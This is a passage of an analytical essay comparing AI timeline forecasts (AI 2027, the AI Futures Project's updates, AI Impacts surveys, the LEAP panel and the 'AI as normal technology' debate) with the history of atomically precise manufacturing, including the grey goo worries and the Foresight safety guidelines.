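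Cotra's forecast went wrong on knowledge of algorithms, the second of Yudkowsky's three factors. But Yudkowsky had also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Astral Codex Ten finds no shift that large as of 2026. AI has kept improving along roughly the lines Cotra measured. Yudkowsky's instinct about the date was probably better. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, reasoning that researchers would look for a faster approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s.

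Yudkowsky also cited a rule, which he credited to the writer Charles Platt, that people always predict strong AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away. Platt's rule resembles the suspicion that APM is always about 20 years away, but AI forecasts no longer follow it.

### Writing the future one period at a time

A detailed scenario has to date the intermediate steps as well as the end. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They relied on trends, war games, expert comments and experience at OpenAI. For roughly the first two years, the scenario mostly extends trends that were already measurable. AI then takes over coding, speeds up its own improvement, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

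*AI 2027* gives 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' medians were somewhat later. This is possible because each later year is less likely, but there are many of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In the AI 2027 scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65 percent of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing and staff to grow more slowly later, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate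 of the pace to about 75 percent.

This average combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that models would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found progress there surprisingly slow. But the scenario underestimated company earnings. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

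The most serious shortfall was in how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives the whole second half of the story. Second Thoughts objected that, by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that point. The 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores, data centres and other measures less directly related to the speed-up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 scenario essay, *Situational Awareness*, also has human-level AI arriving by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four can't be graded yet.

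### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project revises its forecast dates every few months, and has moved them both earlier and later. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because of newer time-horizon measurements. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

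By August the group was less happy with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

The large change came on 10 November. METR had guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although much the same quantity had previously been far behind it. Three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

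All of them now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The post gives several routes to the first of these dates:

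| What the forecast extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to do, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff say they get from AI | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
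| Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these forecasts use staged development to predict an end state. Forecasters measure some property of present AI, decide what value it would have in the end state, and extend the trend to that value. Cotra did the same with computing. Staged-development and end-state forecasts therefore overlap much more for AI than they did for APM, where nobody had a similar quantity to extend.

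The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use information from one company about the same few months. At the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, a speed-up of 1.3 times, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 times, the same figure the group used for May 2026 in one version of its model, so AI's contribution would hardly have grown since the spring. The last row also depends on simulation runs that were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion, and they said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

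### What 2,778 researchers expected

Surveys avoid relying on one group's model. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect various milestones. In 2022, 738 of them answered, and in 2023, after the survey expanded from two publication venues to six, 2,778 did. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The median date for it moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

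The same people gave a much later date when asked about jobs. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116 in the 2023 survey, down from 2164. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the difference by saying that full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job that way too. The 69 years between the answers seem to come mostly from the wording, which makes it hard to treat either date as what researchers believe.

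Analysts must also choose how to turn the answers into one date. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and there is more than one reasonable way to do each step (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). As an example of the second step, suppose three researchers give middle dates of 2030, 2050 and 2200. Their median is 2050, but their average is 2093.

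Some of the survey's shorter-range questions have started to resolve. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the seven on the Millennium Prize list, which each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also on the list, followed in November.

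### Superforecasters and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute compares experts with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. In its 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. It happened in 2025. Knowing about AI helped, but the experts' median forecast was still five years too late for an event only three years away.

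Since 2025 the Institute has regularly surveyed the several hundred members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30 percent.

The panel's widely quoted figure of 23 percent for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is easy to misread. The Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, but first reported the answer as the chance of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would say so would give the same answer as one who saw a 23 percent chance that all of them would. The Institute changed the wording after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on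 *Introducing LEAP*.

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80 percent time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which it did in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he forecast that AI would score only 32 percent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

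Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to think in ratios. The same amount of progress that raises one score from 2 to 4 percent might raise another from 10 to 20 percent, but Todd's intuition had been closer to 12 percent.

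Some developments came sooner than the forecasters thought, but most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says they were right about that.

The panel and the AI Futures authors disagree most about whether AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that two years would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent and superforecasters gave 8 percent. Progress would have to be three times as fast as it was in those six years. METR's estimate for Anthropic this autumn was about twice as fast.

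### The range of dates in late 2026

Others besides the AI Futures authors also changed their minds in November. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The results in mathematics were a major reason for the change.

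Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, still expects a much longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He has argued for some time that AI can't simply improve its own software faster and faster, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. He also thinks AI will have to gain several more abilities before it can replace people in most jobs, and that developing them will take much more computing power and data.

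The gap between 2027 and 2040 overstates this disagreement, because full automation requires more than AI that can do white-collar work. On a more comparable question, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. AI Futures gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of its version of this happening before 2028. The difference matters, but someone planning for either forecast would have to take the next two years seriously.

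Platt's rule no longer describes the AI forecasts. The median wait was 32 years in Cotra's report, and is now 14 years for Erdil and one or two for the AI Futures forecasters. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology kept pushing its dates back as they approached, whereas the AI dates have moved earlier in response to new measurements and results. The latest dates could still be wrong, since forecasters can overreact to a few remarkable months.

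### Too early and too late

Early AI forecasters made much the same mistake as early APM forecasters. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The Archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how common failures were, but Simon and Minsky were leading figures in the field.

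Some recent forecasts were too early as well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, and only the one about an olympiad gold medal came true on time. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger chooses the most publicized predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

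| Who and when | What | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer is world chess champion | By 1968 | 1997, 29 years later |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | Not by then |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI makes radiologists unnecessary | By 2021 | Not by then |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2035 | 2025, 10 years sooner |
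| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a problem like those on the Millennium list | About 2054 | 2026, 28 years sooner |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | By the end of 2025 | Not by then |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Not by then |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Most LEAP panellists, 2025 | 80 percent time horizon of three hours | End of 2026 | April 2026 |

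If a record like this is used to correct new forecasts, the size of the correction depends entirely on which past forecast it comes from. Simon and Newell expected to wait 10 years for a computer chess champion and the wait was 39, so their forecast needs multiplying by 3.9. The researchers of December 2024 expected to wait about 30 years and the wait was two, which gives a multiplier of about 0.07. Erdil's forecast of 14 years until full automation becomes 55 years with the first multiplier and one year with the second.

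Forecasts by the heads of AI companies might still deserve a separate correction. Todd finds that these executives were a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, and that whatever they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. That is useful for predicting the next product, but nobody knows whether it would hold for superintelligence, since their forecasts of it have not yet been tested.

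The table also exaggerates the contrast with APM. Suppose experts in 2024 forecast that AI would reach each of ten milestones in 2050. In 2026, we can score only the milestones that AI has already reached, and the forecasts for those will all be too late. We can't identify any forecasts that were too early until 2050. Nobody has built a nanofactory, however, so the only dated forecasts of one that we can score so far are those that were too early.

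Forecasts of a quantity on a fixed date are a fairer test, because they can miss in either direction. The LEAP forecasts that Todd scored were mostly too low, while those in *AI 2027* were on average too high. Both sets covered many of the same months and similar technology, so the direction of the error depended heavily on who was forecasting. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has a longer record, which is also mixed. It has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

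The forecasts whose dates were too late mostly concern intermediate steps, such as test scores and particular proofs, while several of the worst forecasts whose dates were too early concern machines that can do everything people do. APM has at least one example of each kind. In 2023 a physicist thought that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and CBN Nano Technologies reported doing it three years later, though on silicon instead of diamond. Kurzweil expected the whole technology by 2025, which was too early. So a forecaster can underestimate how soon each new result will arrive and still expect the end state too early.

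## Why the steps led to different rates of progress in nanotechnology and AI

After IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms, no customer had a reason to pay for the next step towards a nanofactory. AI companies, by contrast, sell each model while they build its successor. The table compares the revenue of two small non-profit organisations that promote APM with Anthropic's revenue. Open Philanthropy looked up the non-profits' figures, and Anthropic's come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

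| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, revenue | $2,194 | 2013 |
| Foresight Institute, revenue | $814,135 | 2013 |
| CBN Nano Technologies, announced project | about C$44 million a year | from 2019 |
| US National Nanotechnology Initiative, budget | over $1.5 billion | 2015 |
| Anthropic, revenue | $17 billion | July to September 2026 |

Anthropic took in as much revenue in about six minutes as the Foresight Institute did in a year. The federal programme is a fairer comparison, because Foresight is a small charity and Anthropic is a company with customers. The programme funded research with shorter-term goals, and only some of it was relevant to APM.

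Some steps towards APM earn money, but they usually lead to other technologies. Sales of designed medicines and enzymes, for instance, don't fund work on a programmable arm. CBN planned to start with fraud-proof security features in an attempt to find a product that would also be a step towards APM. In AI, the ability a company sells is often one it needs for further progress, because a model that writes code for customers can also write code for the people building its successor.

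That income could still fall short. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If customers' spending levelled off, Anthropic could not keep buying computing power at the pace that many AI forecasts assume.

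### Feedback before the end state

A nanofactory could build more nanofactories, but only once the first one works. Until then, APM researchers have to make nearly all their tools in other ways. AI began to help with AI research much earlier in its development. *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), an essay on self-improving AI, reports that the Anthropic Institute used internal figures in May 2026 to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. A few months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI.

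This kind of feedback doesn't necessarily lead to an explosion. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that an explosion would require models to keep producing better models, with each improvement bigger than the last, without losing efficiency along the way. The essay predicts that friction will undermine all three conditions, making progress look more linear than exponential.

A simple model shows how much depends on the friction. Suppose researchers improve AI by one unit. The better AI helps them gain another *r* units, that gain helps them make *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

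1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

Feedback doubles the original gain when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit. Before the first nanofactory, APM has an *r* close to zero. The AI Futures Project inferred this autumn that AI alone was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which in this crude model gives an *r* of about 0.4. So AI has feedback that APM lacked, though not yet enough for runaway growth. Better models could raise *r*, but a shortage of computing power could limit it.

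### A common measure and a method that scales

METR and Epoch AI can place most leading models on a single scale. Nobody can measure progress toward APM this way, and APM lacks even a precise definition. Open Philanthropy asked five people when APM might arrive and couldn't tell how much they disagreed, since they may have had different levels of capability in mind.

A shared scale also helps researchers decide which ideas to keep. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that benchmarks make AI research efficient because a paper that beats the best existing score is probably a good one. The drawback is that researchers concentrate on whatever is easy to score. Chemists have no comparable score for how much closer a new molecular tool brings them to a nanofactory.

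AI has also had a method that kept working. Companies trained similar neural networks with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and the results improved in coding, mathematics and many other subjects. In APM, each step has tended to need its own invention. For example, CBN's carbon tool usually worked on silicon covered with hydrogen but failed almost half the time on bare silicon. More money would buy more attempts, but nobody has found an input that APM researchers can simply increase to get the next reaction.

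Relying on one method also carries a risk. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor point out that AI researchers have a history of concentrating on popular ideas and that they neglected neural networks for decades. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the past ten years. If it has a limit, most of the industry will reach it at about the same time.

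The later obstacles to APM were apparent early on. Researchers would have to move from soft machines to hard ones, and then make a machine that could build its own parts. It is less clear whether AI still faces a comparable obstacle.

How reassuring these differences are depends on why APM was slow. If it mainly lacked customers, AI does not have that problem. But if APM's designers had the wrong idea of how small machines should work, then AI's revenue is little evidence that AI researchers have the right idea of how to build superintelligence.

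### Why APM was slow

In Soft Machines, Richard Jones sorts the explanations into political, practical and conceptual ones. Many of APM's supporters prefer the political explanation, that a conservative scientific establishment feared disruption and steered the money into ordinary materials science. Jones doesn't believe it, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a great way to advance a scientific career. He also notes that the bad-tempered debates of the early 2000s took place mostly in the United States, and asks why China wouldn't have developed molecular nanotechnology by now if it was easy.

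The question is a fair challenge to anyone who blames American politics alone, but supporters can reply that APM is hard and that prejudice slowed its progress further. The American dispute also had some influence abroad. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive of molecular manufacturing in a 2004 report. According to Open Philanthropy, the relevant pages cited only the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist.

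In 2015, Drexler attributed the stalled progress to widespread misconceptions about APM, research projects that aimed at shorter-term goals, and a lack of coordination between them, none of which required a hostile establishment. He thought the field lacked agreement on whether APM was feasible or how to build it. Jones told Open Philanthropy that the main cause was the difficulty of the science, though he accepted that ambitious, uncertain projects have trouble getting funded. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

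Drexler has since moved closer to the practical explanation. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he calls protein design "remarkably difficult" and describes 40 years of disappointing progress. If the soft path was held up by the lack of better protein design, clearing up misconceptions about nanofactories would have been of limited help.

One commentator on the missed forecasts argues instead that nobody stood to gain enough. Investors would have had to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years, and might then have lost the profits to competitors, because people would use the first assemblers to make better ones. Similarly, early work on operating systems gave IBM, Bell Labs and DEC little advantage over Microsoft and Apple. A government could have paid instead. *Engines of Creation* assumed that at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project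 or the Apollo programme, but the commentator argues that the United States could do so only from about 1940 to 1969.

The part about investors fits the funding figures well. The part about government is harder to judge, since AI companies have organised enormous projects without a government running them. Perhaps a capable government matters most when companies can't sell the results of a technology's early steps.

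Jones's conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from living cells. The approaches that reached laboratory demonstrations, such as Feringa's molecular motors and the DNA nanotechnology that Ned Seeman founded, draw on how biology works at the nanoscale and look very different from mechanical engineering. This gives Jones's explanation some support, but chemists and biologists also wanted those results for other reasons, so their fields might well have got further than Drexler's even if his designs were sound.

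### What would separate the explanations

CBN's programme is the closest thing to a test of whether prejudice or practical difficulty was the main obstacle on the hard path. The company could work for years without persuading academic reviewers, and its C$220 million project was comparable in size to the sum Jones had suggested, though Jones would have spent the money on a different kind of molecular machine. If prejudice had been the main obstacle, progress should have been quick once the company had funding. It has so far published a few reactions and some very small carbon structures, which favours the practical explanation. But it also got past the problem of the unknown microscope tip, so money and persistence clearly helped.

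None of this tests the conceptual explanation yet. A physicist trying to control a few atoms will see much the same failures whether the tools are crude or the design is mistaken. Early ironworkers could have given many good reasons why nobody would ever make a precise gear from such uneven metal, yet such gears were eventually made.

A working part would be more informative than another reaction. If somebody built a stiff bearing a few nanometres across and ran it in a vacuum for millions of cycles without its surfaces sticking or rearranging, Jones's explanation would be much less convincing. His explanation would look right if well-made bearings kept seizing while softer machines modelled on biology improved.

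The other explanations lead to different predictions. If misconceptions held the field back, the papers of 2025 and 2026 should lead more laboratories to join it within a few years. If a lack of money did, investment should rise soon after someone sells a product such as CBN's security features. If the science is simply hard, extra laboratories and investment will help, but new obstacles will keep appearing and each will take years to overcome.

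### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will lag far behind its measured abilities. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the transformative effects to take decades.

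The game-playing program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars, one of the paper's examples, improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. Their progress took more than two decades because safety limited how much the developers could expand each round of driving.

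*Lab vs. Life* discusses how the same limit could apply to AI's own abilities if models have to learn from field trials. Suppose a model needs 40 rounds of practice in real workplaces to learn a skill, and each round takes three months. Learning the skill would then take ten years, however fast the model thinks. Its scores on computer-based tasks could rise the whole time, much as protein design improved while nobody built a programmable arm.

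In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the essay's framework was still correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. His team had tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability, which includes models behaving consistently and detecting their own failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

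He also explained why faster coding hasn't replaced software engineers. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI does a share *s* of a job *k* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

With *s* at one third and *k* at 10, the factor is 1.43. Even instant coding would raise it only to 1.5. Medicine has the same problem. Clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and designing a drug faster doesn't shorten them.

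Narayanan expects AI to keep doing much better on tasks with checkable results than on tasks that depend on creativity or judgement. He said models seemed nowhere close to the famous eureka moments of science, with perhaps a few exceptions in areas like the Erdős problems. Four months later, Levent Alpöge had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The result fits Narayanan's distinction because a computer can check a proof, but checkable work turned out to include much that people would have called creative.

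### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and the most detailed one, argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had described how slowly hospitals and courts adopt new predictive software, and mentioned a sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly did so without going through their institutions. It also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have taken decades because their software learned inefficiently from each mile, and later AI could learn more from less data.

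The two sides also interpret the adoption figures differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey that found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours are the right measure, because a politician could get an important policy from a chatbot in one session. The figures also predate enormous growth in Anthropic's revenue.

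The most important argument is that AI companies are the users who matter most for self-improvement. They can start using a new model almost at once, with no clinical trial and little regulation, so slow adoption by hospitals could delay cures for decades without delaying superintelligence. Much AI research also takes place inside computers, whereas the remaining steps to a nanofactory all involve making physical things.

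It therefore helps to specify which gap a forecaster means. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a popular set of views in which AI soon automates its own improvement, quickly becomes far more capable than any person, and transforms the world shortly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strongest against the rapid transformation. It gives less reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence, except where AI research needs judgement that nobody knows how to score. Models did poorly when they tried to invent a training method and design evaluations, which suggests that the need for such judgement may be a real obstacle, but they have been improving at this work.

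*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects would not prove that AI belongs with earlier technologies, because something can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The AI Futures Project makes a related point about speed. Its forecasts contain no sudden jumps, but their curves become very steep.

It is hard to say what would settle the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thought it strange that people came to agree with them after finding GPT-5 disappointing. Their thesis is about what happens between a better model and its effects, so a single weak model doesn't support it, and a strong one presumably wouldn't refute it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports a more definite test from Narayanan, who said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant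 worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents can do far more unaided than those of early 2025, but Epoch AI found that even the newest fell short of an employee's standard, so both sides could still claim that the result supports them.

### AI-designed nanotechnology

The two cases are also no longer independent. Drexler argues that AI has removed the obstacle that held up his 1981 plan by making protein design practical, through programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer ones that generate designs. He admits that a long series of developments remains, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and the pace of progress to depend on AI.

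How much AI would speed up the project depends heavily on that expectation. If design is 90 percent of the remaining work and AI does it a hundred times as fast, while the other work goes no faster, the whole project goes about nine times as fast. If design is 30 percent, the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

Design was probably the bottleneck on the soft path for decades. On the hard path, Freitas and Merkle already had a detailed design for their carbon tool, but the experiments on diamond still failed, so more designs wouldn't have helped.

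Jones thinks AI could plausibly help APM quickly if politics alone had held it back, but he doubts that it could if Drexler's concept is wrong. AI might also find a better concept, in which case the first machines to make large, atomically precise products could resemble living cells more than small factories.

AI's role in recent work on APM makes that period less useful for judging AI forecasts. If AI designs a nanofactory in 2035, that won't mean that someone in 2010 should have extrapolated from single-atom experiments. The decades before about 2020 are a better test because AI contributed little to progress in APM then.

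Some AI forecasts depend on nanotechnology. Jones notes that Kurzweil's forecasts relied on it to give superhuman AI control over the physical world, and to build the tiny robots that would repair bodies and read out brains. Drexler now thinks less depends on nanotechnology, because he expects advances in robotics, production and automated research to have broadly similar implications to it. He also describes physical technologies as secondary to AI.

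## What nanotechnology safety work prepared for and what it met

Safety work on nanotechnology began with machines that nobody could build. Drexler warned about them in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, three years before Eigler moved xenon atoms across nickel. Work on the hazards of products already on sale came later, mostly from other people.

### Grey goo

Grey goo, the fear that self-copying machines would consume the living world, depends on exponential growth. Drexler's example was a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine would become about 69 billion. If nothing limited their growth, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, although Drexler noted that they would run out of chemicals long before that. The danger was a replicator that could use living things as raw material. Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria"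 that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas estimated how quickly self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere. The machines would give off heat as they took living matter apart and rebuilt it. Freitas calculated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need roughly 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to notice. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could provide early detection in every case he examined, but people would still need a way to stop the machines.

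Drexler had proposed some defences in 1986. One was a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with assemblers at its centre and a charge that would destroy them if anyone broke in. Researchers could use it to design and test devices without getting hold of an assembler. Another was "active shields", which would hunt dangerous replicators outside the laboratory much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Nobody could test either idea, because building them would take the same technology they were supposed to guard against.

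### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for developers. Drexler and Ralph Merkle were among the twelve participants. In the version that the Foresight Institute published in 2000, the central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It suggested several ways to design for this:

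| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Artificial "vitamins" | The machine needs a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so it stops if it escapes |
| Broadcast control | The machine replicates only while an outside transmitter sends it signals |
| Encrypted blueprints | Any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, so a faulty copy can't work and replicators can't evolve |
| Termination dates | The machine shuts down after a set time |
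| Audit trails | Each replication leaves a record that investigators can follow |

The participants hoped that companies would adopt the rules voluntarily, perhaps in return for cheaper insurance. As a group, they didn't endorse a treaty. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

Their model was the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But biologists were already splicing DNA when they wrote those rules, so they could test their safeguards, while nanotechnologists had no replicator to test. In 1976 Roy Curtiss's laboratory offered a weakened strain of bacteria that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory, which is essentially the "vitamin" idea. Other scientists could check whether the bacteria died without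 those nutrients.

The organisers also wanted research sponsors to endorse the rules. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, writes that explicitly discussing long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". Jacobstein turned the rules into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Nobody at the time knew how to build a dangerous replicator, so any laboratory could truthfully have given itself full marks for not building one.

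### Factories that can't escape

Drexler had by then stopped treating replicators as a necessary part of the technology. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that can function in the wild. Nanofactories could still multiply exponentially, but each would need purified raw materials and would be no more mobile than a desktop printer. According to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a robot arm taken out of such a factory would stop working, like a light bulb pulled from its socket.

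This removed the most likely route to an accident, because a manufacturer would have no reason to develop anything like a wild replicator. Someone could still make one on purpose, and in 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that somebody would probably try eventually. The builder would have to fit a mobile factory, a system for harvesting and processing raw materials, and a computer into something too small to clean up easily, all for no practical benefit.

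Drexler came to regret how he had presented the danger. In Drexler (2004), *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he calls the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction" and says he should have picked a less catchy name. He also wishes he had started sooner to describe a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet. He worried more about how people would choose to use powerful technologies while competing for money and military advantage.

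A nanofactory that complied with all the rules about replicators could still make weapons. Phoenix's examples included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance. He thought attacking with nanofactory-built weapons would be much easier than defending against them. This was one reason he feared that a country might use force to keep a rival from getting nanofactories.

Drexler suggested designing nanofactories that could make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. That might work for a factory sold to the public, but a government that built its own could leave the restriction out. In his version of the Guidelines, Jacobstein accepted that the main risk was what the factories would make. He suggested that arms treaties might cover particular weapons without restricting the manufacturing technology.

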